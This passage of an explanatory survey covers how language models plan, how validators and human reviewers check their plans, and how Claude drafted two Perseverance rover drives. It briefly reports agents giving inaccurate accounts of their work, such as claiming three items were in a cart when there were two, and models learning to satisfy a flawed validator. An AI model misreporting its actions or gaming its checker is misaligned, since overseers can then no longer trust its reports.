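Someone has to write a validator's rules, review them and correct them when an approved plan fails. Better language models might make this work unnecessary. Since late 2024, the language models that plan best have been reasoning models.

### o1 and the Blocksworld problems

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model to attract wide attention. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on the 600 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had mostly failed, renamed versions of those problems, and 110 longer problems. OpenAI has since replaced the model several times, so its scores are out of date.

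| Problems | GPT-4 (2023) | o1-preview (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 34% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 52.8% |
| Random strings as names | 2% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks, 20–40 steps | – | 23.6% |

Renaming still cut o1-preview's successes by almost half, and longer plans cut them even more. If the model had made errors at a constant rate per step, its 97.8% accuracy on plans of about eight steps would imply about 92% on plans of 30 steps. The actual figure was 23.6%, which suggests that long plans were harder to find for reasons beyond the extra chances for error.

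o1-preview also usually failed to recognise impossible tasks. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the goals of 100 problems so that no plan could reach them. The model called 27 unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. VAL would reject all 54, but a user without a validator could not easily tell them from valid plans.

An answer from o1-preview cost about 42 cents, compared with about three cents for a single GPT-4 attempt in the 2023 study. The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

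Valmeekam et al. (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, the journal version of the o1 study, found that other ways of using extra computation did as well as o1 at the same price. They also improved o1's results by making it part of a larger system, contrary to OpenAI's advice. In the TravelPlanner results, critics also helped o1-preview, and much more than they helped the older models, apparently because a better model can make better use of the objections.

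### Newer models against the best planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked its plans.

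The planners had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. LAMA is the usual baseline in studies of language models, and Scorpion Maidu won the competition's track for planners that don't have to find an optimal plan. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
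| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
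| Total of 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. It comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Because their strengths differ, running both would solve more tasks than either alone. Taking the better of the two in each domain gives 279 solved tasks, and trying both on every task would solve at least that many.

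Renaming everything with random strings no longer ruins the results. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure despite the renaming, but never the other four domains. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four when the names were disguised, so recognising a familiar domain can't account for most of its success.

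The totals don't show that the two kinds of program fail differently. A planner that runs out of time returns nothing, so its user knows the task is unsolved, but a language model may return an invalid plan. Gemini failed 115 of the 360 tasks, or 32%. Corrêa and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were invalid plans rather than missing ones, so Gemini returned invalid plans for at most 32% of the tasks. If VAL checked every plan, as it did in the study, the user would receive the same 245 valid plans and no invalid ones.

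The newest results outside PDDL are more modest. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on spatial puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest planning average, at 49.8%. On the easy puzzles it scored 81.9%, while people scored 99.9%. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), a test that includes travel planning, models generally did better the more they used tools to look up times, connections and prices. The best model, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, made about 224 tool calls per task. Models therefore now do some of the checking themselves as they run, and the user pays for it.

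### The price of a correct plan

The original Blocksworld problems allow a rough comparison of cost, because researchers have tried all the main arrangements on them. The prices are from 2023 and 2024.

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem | Wrong plans delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 100% | about 0.3 seconds of computing | none |
| GPT-4 alone | 34% | $0.09 | 66% |
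| GPT-4 with VAL, up to 15 rounds | about 88% | about $0.78 | none |
| o1-preview alone | 97.8% | $0.43 | 2.2% |
| o1-preview with VAL | at least 97.8% | about $0.43 | none |

The third row is an estimate, based on $0.03 for a first attempt at every problem and $1 of back-prompting for each of the 66% that fail. The $1 is an average over three domains, including renamed problems on which GPT-4 usually used up all its rounds, so $0.78 is probably too high for ordinary Blocksworld. The last row is also an estimate, on the assumption that a retry costs as much as the first attempt and is as likely to succeed.

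For o1-preview, the validator adds almost nothing to the price and removes the remaining 2.2% of plans that are wrong. The planner beats every other arrangement here, but it needs the same files as VAL. On Corrêa and colleagues' harder tasks, planners typically took seconds on one core with 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

A simple formula shows when a dearer model is worth its price. Suppose each draft has a probability *p* of being valid, independently of the others, and a validator accepts exactly the valid ones. Let *E* be the expected number of drafts until one passes. The first draft always counts, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the process starts again, so

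*E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

If a draft costs *c*, a check costs *v* and a draft passes with probability *p*, an accepted plan costs (*c* + *v*)/*p* on average. When checks are free, the more expensive model is cheaper per accepted plan only if its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its price. o1-preview cost 14 times as much per draft as GPT-4 and succeeded 2.9 times as often, so GPT-4 with free checks would have been cheaper per accepted plan.

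Expensive checks reverse this, because a weak model needs more of them:

| Cost of one check | GPT-4, per accepted plan | o1-preview, per accepted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.09 | $0.43 |
| $0.18 | $0.62 | $0.61 |
| $1 | $3.03 | $1.45 |
| $5 | $14.79 | $5.54 |

The two models cost the same when a check costs about 18 cents. Running VAL costs far less than that per check, and having a person read every draft costs far more.

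The formula overrates weak models because it assumes their drafts are independent, and they are not. GPT-4 tended to keep failing on the same Blocksworld problems. A stronger model may be the only one that can find a plan for problems like these, even if each draft costs more.

Ignoring the cost of redrafting, a validator that costs *F* to build pays for itself after about *F*/((1 − *p*)*L*) plans, where *p* is the share of plans the model gets right and *L* is the damage a wrong plan does. If a domain file takes $2,000 of a specialist's time and a wrong plan does $10 of damage, the file pays for itself after about 300 plans with GPT-4's accuracy and about 9,000 with o1-preview's.

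Better models therefore weaken the case for a validator when mistakes are cheap and each domain file can be used for only a few plans. But if a wrong plan does $10,000 of damage, the same file pays for itself after nine or ten plans, even with o1-preview. Where the domain file already exists, the only remaining cost is running the check.

### Checking that a plan is optimal

A validator can add up the cost of a plan, but the total doesn't show whether a cheaper plan exists. Checking that requires knowing the lowest possible cost, or at least a *lower bound*, a figure that no valid plan can cost less than.

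Any plan for the four-block puzzle needs at least four steps, two for each of the two blocks that have to move. The four-step plan meets this lower bound, so it must be optimal. If we had just a six-step plan, we could conclude from the bound only that the plan is at most 50% longer than necessary.

Planners that guarantee optimality calculate such bounds as they search. Many use A*, a search method from 1968. For every partial plan, A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, called a *heuristic*, and then extends the partial plan with the lowest sum. The heuristic must be *admissible*, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost. When A* selects a complete plan, every remaining partial plan has a sum at least as high. Since the heuristic never overestimates, none of them can lead to a lower-cost plan.

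Guaranteeing an optimal plan takes a lot of computation because the search has to rule out every plan that might be better. In Liu and colleagues' tyre-changing problems, for example, Fast Downward usually ran out of time unless it was allowed to return any valid plan.

The guarantee also fails if the heuristic's estimates are sometimes too high, because the planner can then pass over the best plan and return a worse one as optimal. *LeanPlan* (2026) therefore combines heuristics written by a language model with proofs that they are admissible (never too high).

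Language models themselves give no such guarantee, and their valid plans are often longer than necessary. Wang et al. (2024), in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's O1 Models*, found that o1-preview often included redundant actions. Kumar and Cohen tested DeepSeek V3 on a small grid of two rooms, with corrections from 60 training problems in the prompt. It reached the goal without breaking a rule in 89% of cases, but took the shortest route in only 77%. A validator would pass all of the 89%, including the longer routes. A program can easily find the shortest route on an eight-by-eight grid, but doing so in Sokoban can be impossible in practice.

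Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, but their comparison with Gemini counts any valid plan as a success, as is common. *A complementary study on PlanGPT* (2026) adds plan cost and generation time to its evaluation because earlier work had reported only the share of problems solved. A user who needs the lowest-cost plan will probably need a classical planner, however good the drafts from language models become.

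### Validators used in training

A validator can also help train the model. If it can sort good plans from bad, the good ones can serve as training data, and the model may need fewer corrections later.

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained models in two phases with a method called PDDL-Instruct. The first phase used valid and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations of why each action was or wasn't possible. In the second, the model wrote out every action with the state before and after it, VAL checked each transition, and the verdicts became further training material. The researchers then tested the model on 100 new problems per domain without giving it any feedback. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, a small open model:

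| | Before training | Trained with "valid" or "invalid" | Trained with detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 89% | 94% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1% | 49% | 64% |
| Logistics | 11% | 72% | 79% |

Detailed feedback during training helped most in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had been unable to use such feedback when it received it during the task. Training apparently gives a model time to learn what the strange names mean. The published GPT-4 results are similar but hard to interpret, because Verma and colleagues report running everything on two RTX 3080 graphics cards, which are far too small to train GPT-4.

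These gains leave a validator with fewer drafts to check, but it is still needed. By the formula above, the expected number of drafts per accepted plan falls from 3.6 to 1.06 in Blocksworld and from 100 to 1.6 in Mystery Blocksworld. Without a validator, six of every 100 Blocksworld plans would still be wrong, as would 36 of every 100 Mystery Blocksworld plans. Verma and colleagues suggest combining the trained model with an LLM-Modulo loop.

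A model can also learn from its own accepted plans. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) had Qwen3-14B replan in Blocksworld after an unexpected change to the arrangement of the blocks. The model can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. With reasoning on and up to eight attempts per problem, it produced plans that VAL accepted for 24 of 32 problems. Salas then trained the same model on those 24 plans to answer without reasoning.

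| Qwen3-14B | Valid plans for 80 new problems |
|---|---|
| Without reasoning, before training | 1 |
| With reasoning, before training | 30 |
| Without reasoning, after training | 57 |

The trained version took about 1/56 as long as the reasoning version. It also succeeded more often, so it was about 106 times as fast per valid plan. Salas repeated the training with eight other random seeds and got valid plans for between 45 and 70 of the 80 problems, so the gain is real, at least for this one kind of problem.

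It is less clear that VAL's selection made the training data better. In the first comparison, a model trained on plans that VAL selected solved 102 of 160 problems, and one trained on plans that Qwen selected for itself solved 69. Over eight further seeds, VAL's selection was clearly better twice, clearly worse once and not clearly different five times. The lack of a consistent difference may be partly because the two sets of training plans were similar. For 13 of the 24 problems, the only candidate plan was valid, so both methods had to choose it.

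Selection mattered more in a study where most of the candidate plans were invalid. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3 4B, attempt 1,000 Blocksworld problems. They trained it on its own valid answers and repeated the process for five generations. The average number of solved problems rose from 52 to 154. When they kept the invalid answers as well, it rose only to 79, even though the fifth generation had 4,017 training examples instead of 356. The models were tested on the same problems that supplied the training data, and the final model trained only on valid answers still failed about 85% of them.

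The study also proves that training on accepted plans is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a basic method of that kind, adjusts a model in the direction

(1/*N*) Σ *R*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where π(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*ᵢ to problem *x*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ is the reward and *N* is the number of answers. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the rejected answers drop out of the sum. What remains points in the same direction as ordinary training on the accepted answers. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) makes the reward explicit and uses VAL's verdict directly.

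The model then learns to produce plans the validator accepts, even when the validator is wrong. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues warn that a validator's biases could accumulate over the generations. For example, with the Blocksworld file that lacks the "clear" precondition, the validator accepts both the correct four-step plan and the impossible two-step one. The study's procedure keeps only the shortest accepted plan for each problem, so if the model produced both, it would train on the impossible one.

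Running VAL again when the model is in use would not catch a mistake that training had taught from VAL's file if VAL still had the same file, because it would accept the mistake again. The check catches slips that remain after training, but catching a mistake in the rules takes another source, such as a simulator, a test on the real equipment or a person who knows that a covered block can't be picked up.

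## People correcting a model's draft plan: the controlled studies

When a validator's rules are wrong, or nobody has written any, someone has to read the plan and judge it. A few studies have measured how well people do this, and whether a model's draft helps them plan.

### Blocksworld with and without a draft

Valmeekam and colleagues first tested how well people solve Blocksworld problems unaided. They recruited 50 people online, explained the rules, showed them a solved example and gave each person one of the 600 problems used to test GPT-4. Thirty-nine people (78%) produced a valid plan, compared with 34% for GPT-4. Of those 39 plans, 35 were also optimal, although the researchers had not asked for optimal plans.

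A second study, with new participants, compared 49 people who planned unaided with 48 who saw a draft by GPT-4 and a warning that the AI could make mistakes. A valid plan raised each person's bonus from $0.50 to $1.50, and an invalid one reduced it to nothing. Afterwards, everyone filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

| Group | Valid plans | Failed |
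|---|---|---|
| Baseline study, unaided | 39 of 50 (78%) | 11 |
| Second study, unaided | 39 of 49 (80%) | 10 |
| Second study, with GPT-4's draft | 33 of 48 (69%) | 15 |

People with a draft failed more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). A gap at least this large would appear in about one in five such studies even if drafts had no effect. The groups also did not differ significantly in time taken (p = 0.92) or workload (p = 0.52).

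With groups this small, the result is compatible with anything from drafts lowering the success rate by 28 percentage points to raising it by six. Reliably detecting a true gap of 11 points would take about 250 people per group. The study therefore makes a large benefit from drafts unlikely, but it doesn't show that drafts make people plan worse. The lack of a large benefit is surprising because some of the drafts were probably right. If GPT-4's usual success rate applied, about 16 of the 48 people received a valid plan and only needed to submit it.

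In an earlier run by Valmeekam and colleagues, by contrast, people given a draft succeeded more often. With drafts from the weaker Instruct-GPT3, 18 of 22 people succeeded, compared with 17 of 23 without a draft. That difference could easily be due to chance too.

Few of the failures came from people trusting a wrong draft. Three of the 48 people mistook a wrong draft for a correct one, and two of them submitted it. The other 13 who failed wrote an invalid plan of their own or made mistakes while changing the draft. If about 32 drafts were wrong, people mistook roughly 9% of them for correct ones, whereas GPT-4 accepted 19% of invalid Blocksworld plans when it acted as the checker. A person who rejects a bad draft still has to solve the whole problem, which may be why the drafts saved no time.

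Of the 25 failed plans in the second study, 24 contained an impossible action and one didn't reach the goal. VAL would have caught all 25.

### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people recruited online on more ordinary tasks than Blocksworld, which has only a few rules. An assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each of six tasks and carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, another could correct each action as the assistant carried it out, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people.

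The assistant turned each main step of a plan into a single action, as a tutorial explained. Three of the plans had flaws:

- The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars into one step, so the assistant made only one of the two transactions. The remedy was to split the step.
- The credit card plan left out a step for looking up the full card number.
- The television repair plan ended with an unnecessary step for notifying the user. In the published example, the assistant booked the repair twice.

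The other three plans were correct. The table shows how often the assistant reached the right result, depending on where people could intervene.

| Task | Neither | Plan only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card (flawed plan) | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
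| Set alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan significantly improved the currency results, but only about one person in nine completed both transactions. Editing made the alarm results significantly worse. It also lowered the average score for all three correct plans on the researchers' five-point scale of plan quality. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 made changes, and they used the delete-step button more than twice as often as the add-step button.

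Overseeing the execution clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The plan for that trip was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About a quarter of the people who could correct this ended up with the right trip. Approving a plan therefore doesn't ensure that the task will go well. Of 717 cases with a fully correct plan, 235 ended in a wrong result, and the unedited Japan plan accounts for nearly half of those.

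People who edited plans reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in the plan, than those who only received one.

### Trust in plausible plans

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, the answers hardly depended on whether a plan was flawed:

| Plan | Share who trusted it |
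|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed) | 84% |
| Repay a credit card (flawed) | 84% |
| Book a television repair (flawed) | 94% |
| Set alarms | 96% |
| Book flights | 85% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the correct ones. In the terms used earlier for imperfect checkers, *a* and *b* are equal, so a person's approval gives no information about whether the plan is valid.

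The three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest. In the main study, people who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less, so the perceived risk should have made them more suspicious of the flawed plans.

The figures are a little unfair to the participants, because the question was about the outcome and the flawed credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency plan is better evidence, because it failed every time without editing and 84% of participants still trusted it.

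He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were neatly structured and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The flaws were also hard to see without thinking about how the assistant would execute each step. Everyone had learned the rule of one action per step, but checking a numbered list of 13 sub-steps against it is tedious and better suited to a program. Participants also earned only £0.05 for each high-quality plan.

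### Shared planning interfaces

Better interfaces might make checking easier. In *Cocoa* (2024), a person and a language model share a plan inside a document. The person can edit, take over or rerun steps and correct intermediate results. Sixteen researchers used it on open questions from their own projects and compared it with an ordinary chat window that used the same model.

They edited 28 of the 86 steps, added 12 and deleted four. They rated the system significantly easier to steer than the chat window (a median of 4 against 3 on a five-point scale). Usefulness ratings were the same (3.5), and ease-of-use ratings did not differ significantly. They also spent less of the session just reading output (34% against 54%). These results show that people like having control over a plan and will use it. The study didn't score the results against known answers, so it can't show whether that control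 reduced mistakes.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured mistakes in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a system that shows the user an editable plan, then operates a web browser and records each step. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some experience with such agents.

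In the second study, people used different summaries of the agent's work to judge its finished answers. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the process, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the formats. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

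The third study used a fairer design to compare the ordinary record with a version that added the checklist and linked each item to the evidence. People judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference that could well be chance. The averages in the published table also reveal the counts behind these figures:

| | Ordinary record | With checklist |
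|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist did not help people catch any more wrong answers. People using it found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident in their judgments when they missed one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks caused this added confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so an item got a check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have completed it.

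Here, unlike in the study of everyday tasks, an answer was more likely to be right if people approved it. If 90% of an agent's answers are right and people accept all of those but only 46% of the wrong ones, about 95% of the accepted answers are right.

### The Clever Hans objection

In these studies, people mostly judged a plan or answer once or corrected it. In everyday use, people often keep talking to the model until the plan looks right, then say the model planned it. Valmeekam and colleagues object that the person may have supplied the answer, as with the horse Clever Hans.

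In the tower puzzle that GPT-4 failed to solve, a person could have supplied the one missing idea with a single question. VAL reported only that yellow had to be clear, but a person might have asked, "What if you put yellow on blue first?" The person may think of this as a hint, but it would leave GPT-4 little to plan.

Even a person who gives no hints adds knowledge by deciding when to stop. VAL also adds knowledge this way, but its rules are written down and its messages follow a template, so researchers can measure how much each kind of message contributes. A person's contribution depends on what they know and is much harder to separate from the model's.

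One way to separate the person's contribution from the model's is to test people without a draft. In the Blocksworld study, GPT-4 alone solved 34% of the problems, people with its drafts solved 69%, and people with no draft solved 80%. There is therefore no sign that GPT-4 contributed anything to the joint result. Without the unaided group, human guidance would have appeared to double GPT-4's success rate.

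*Magentic-UI* (2025) tests its system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with a simulated user that comments on the plan and helps when the agent gets stuck. In one version, the simulated user is a smarter model than the agent. In the other, it has extra information about the task. The paper compares the results with human performance and with the agent working without help, but not with the smarter model working alone. Any gain in the first version could therefore come from the smarter model solving the task through its comments.

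For someone who only wants a good plan, it may not matter which ideas came from the person and which from the model. The objection matters when people draw conclusions about the model. A scientist who has guided a model to a good plan may recommend the model to a beginner, who can't supply the same hints and may not notice when a plan is bad.

### What the person knows and the validator doesn't

In many tasks, people are also involved because they supply part of the solution. As with the travel itineraries, they may not mention a preference until seeing a plan reminds them of it, so the preference is missing from the rules that a validator checks or that VeriPlan's users approve.

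In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, seven of the 12 people added preferences while reviewing the plan, and several changed their goal after seeing some results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The request didn't specify which prices to use, so no validator could have chosen between these calculations. In *Cocoa*, one researcher had the system repeat a literature search to cover their preferred venues, and another deleted a step about autonomous vehicles, which they considered a distraction.

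People may also know that the request itself is wrong. In He and colleagues' flight task, the user has an important meeting next Wednesday but asks to fly out and back tomorrow. In their alarm task, the instruction is to move Thursday's 7:30 a.m. alarm to 8:00 p.m. The plans count as correct because they follow these instructions exactly. Someone booking a real trip would know whether tomorrow was Wednesday, and someone setting a real alarm might well have meant the morning. A participant who changed the alarm to 8:00 a.m. would have lowered the plan's score.

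Both controlled studies of planning leave out most of what people could contribute. The participants had no stake in where the blocks went or when the alarm rang, and they were not specialists, unlike the engineers who review rover plans at NASA. The researchers scored them against a fixed answer. The studies fairly test how well ordinary people find errors in someone else's plan, but not how useful people are in planning their own affairs.

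### Which errors people catch

People are best at catching visible errors that conflict with something they already want or know, such as an irrelevant step, an unsuitable source or a missing criterion. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. People also check things that have a clear answer. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, but they often missed an error in another part of the process.

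People are much worse at noticing a faulty detail inside a sensible procedure. In the aquarium task, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the people affected noticed, but none arrived at the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Another person, who was ordering a pizza, believed the agent's record that it had put three items in the cart, when there were only two.

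In each case, the overall plan was reasonable, but a price, an assumption or a claim about what the agent had done was wrong. Reading the plan more carefully wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The currency plan is different because its flaw was in the plan itself, but finding it meant working through the steps one by one, as VAL does.

Omissions are even harder to catch. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the agent's search was complete. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough.

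## The Mars rover drives of December 2025

People in the controlled studies risked losing at most a small bonus. Engineers who approve a bad route for a Mars rover can lose the rover, as NASA did with Spirit, which got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. NASA still let a language model plan two drives for its current rover, Perseverance, with specialists checking the work.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along the rim of Jezero Crater. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written the waypoints. The two main accounts are *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Both organisations took part in the project and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is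 an independent judge of how well it went.

### From orbital images to a driven route

A radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so nobody can steer a rover live. Human drivers study the terrain and send a list of *waypoints*, places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. They usually put them no more than 100 metres apart. For the December drives, the process went roughly like this:

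1. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and guidance from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed images from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, together with data on the slope of the ground. It picked out bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and similar features.
3. It strung together ten-metre segments into a path, criticised the result and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that JPL developed for its rovers.
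4. The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables. Telemetry is the data a rover reports about itself.
5. The rover's human drivers reviewed the route and made small changes.
6. On Mars, the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, chose the exact path between waypoints.

Neither account makes clear whether the engineers repeated the simulation after the drivers changed the route, as they would need to.

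NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, the caption to an annotated map of the second drive, explains that the rover's drivers determined the first stretch themselves, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" is therefore too strong, at least for that drive. The map also shows "keep-in zones", the only areas in which AutoNav may pick a route.

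### What each check could catch

| Check | What it could catch | What it is known to have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's self-critique | Poor waypoints, judging by the orbital data | Claude revised some waypoints, but there are no published examples |
| Simulated rover | Commands the flight software can't run; hazards present in the simulated terrain | No published faults |
| Human drivers | Conflicts with ground-level images or with experience | A narrow corridor between sand ripples, among other minor changes |
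| AutoNav | Rocks, steep slopes and other hazards of shape | No published examples |
| Slip measurement during the drive | Wheels turning without enough progress | No published faults |

Human review is the only layer for which a correction is described. An empty entry for any other layer may mean that the route was good or that nobody published the faults.

JPL describes the simulation as a test of whether the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. That check is closer to what VAL does. The half a million variables describe the rover in detail, but their number doesn't indicate how accurately the simulation represented the ground.

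AutoNav was the final safeguard against obstacles. The rover takes pictures as it rolls, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course to the next waypoint. In JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation made from the second drive's data, black lines in front of the rover show the paths AutoNav was evaluating. AutoNav can map only what is visible from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead. It could steer around a boulder but might not detect that a whole valley was a bad route, so whoever chose the waypoints had to judge that.

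AutoNav also makes it harder to judge Claude's route by the result. If a waypoint led towards a rock and AutoNav steered around it, the drive would still count as a success. AutoNav has managed much longer drives using waypoints chosen by people. In June 2025, for instance, Perseverance covered 411.7 metres in one Martian day, or *sol*, and steered itself for 98% of the way.

### The sand ripples

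Some press reports mention that engineers corrected the route where they had ground-level images that Claude lacked, and Anthropic's account confirms this. The images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. This may be the same change that appears in the opening stretch on NASA's map, though neither source connects the two.

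Claude's mistake, if it was one, came from missing information. JPL states that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, but in this case the human planners had more information. A person who had only the orbital images might well have drawn the same line.

Checking compatibility with the flight software would not have revealed the problem, because a command to drive to a certain point is well formed, and the rover's computer can carry it out, whether the point lies on rock or on sand. In planning terms, the error was in the description of the starting state, as if someone had left "yellow is on orange" out of the Blocksworld problem file. Simulating the drive could have exposed the ripples only if somebody had included them in the simulated terrain.

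Self-critique had the same limitation, because Claude was looking at the same images again. Several checks catch many more faults than one if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 0.1%. But if all three rely on an image that doesn't show the sand clearly, they may all miss the same fault. The drivers' review helped because it used new images.

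The rover can photograph only the terrain visible from where it is parked. For the rest of the route, planners have to rely on images from orbit until the rover gets there and AutoNav examines the terrain.

### When the ground looks safe and isn't

AutoNav is particularly weak on sand because it assesses terrain by its shape. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that ground with a safe shape can still make the wheels slip badly. A smooth patch of loose sand has no rocks to avoid and may not be steep.

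During the drive, the rover also checks for slip by estimating its position in two ways, from how far its wheels have turned and from its camera images. The
second method is called *visual odometry*. Slip is the distance between the two estimated positions divided by the distance travelled according to the wheels. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover ten metres but the images show six metres of progress in the same direction, slip is 40%. If slip exceeds a set limit, the rover stops and waits for instructions. This can stop the rover from digging itself into sand, though not from entering it.

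Experts with ground-level pictures also misjudge sand. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hill called Summerland Trail, which the rover climbed in autumn 2024. The planners expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and the surface looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. Slip measurements during the drives revealed that the soil was looser than the planners had judged, and slip cut many of the drives short even after the team had raised the limits. The planners eventually found a better route on the northern side, where rocks were showing through.

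Limits can also be too strict. The engineers originally set AutoNav to refuse any slope above 16 degrees, based on how a test copy of the earlier rover Curiosity performed in pure sand. In spring 2024, Perseverance reached ground that was steeper or rockier than AutoNav could accept, and the team could not use AutoNav for two months. They later relaxed the settings, after running simulations to make sure the changes would not make the software perform worse overall.

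Late in 2024, the team deliberately switched off a check. The rover was crossing 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, which ended two drives early. For the third drive, the planners disabled the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They did so because the ground there had proved firm and, according to its design specifications, the rover can free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. VeriPlan's users had no comparable information about how much risk they took when they relaxed a rule.

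Chiu and colleagues are trying to make the navigation software account for slip. They trained a model on 43,000 images from about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving, matched with how much the wheels had slipped. The model assigns a high penalty to ground where it predicts high slip or where its predictions are very uncertain. So far they have tried it on a test rover on Earth.

### Would planning take half as long?

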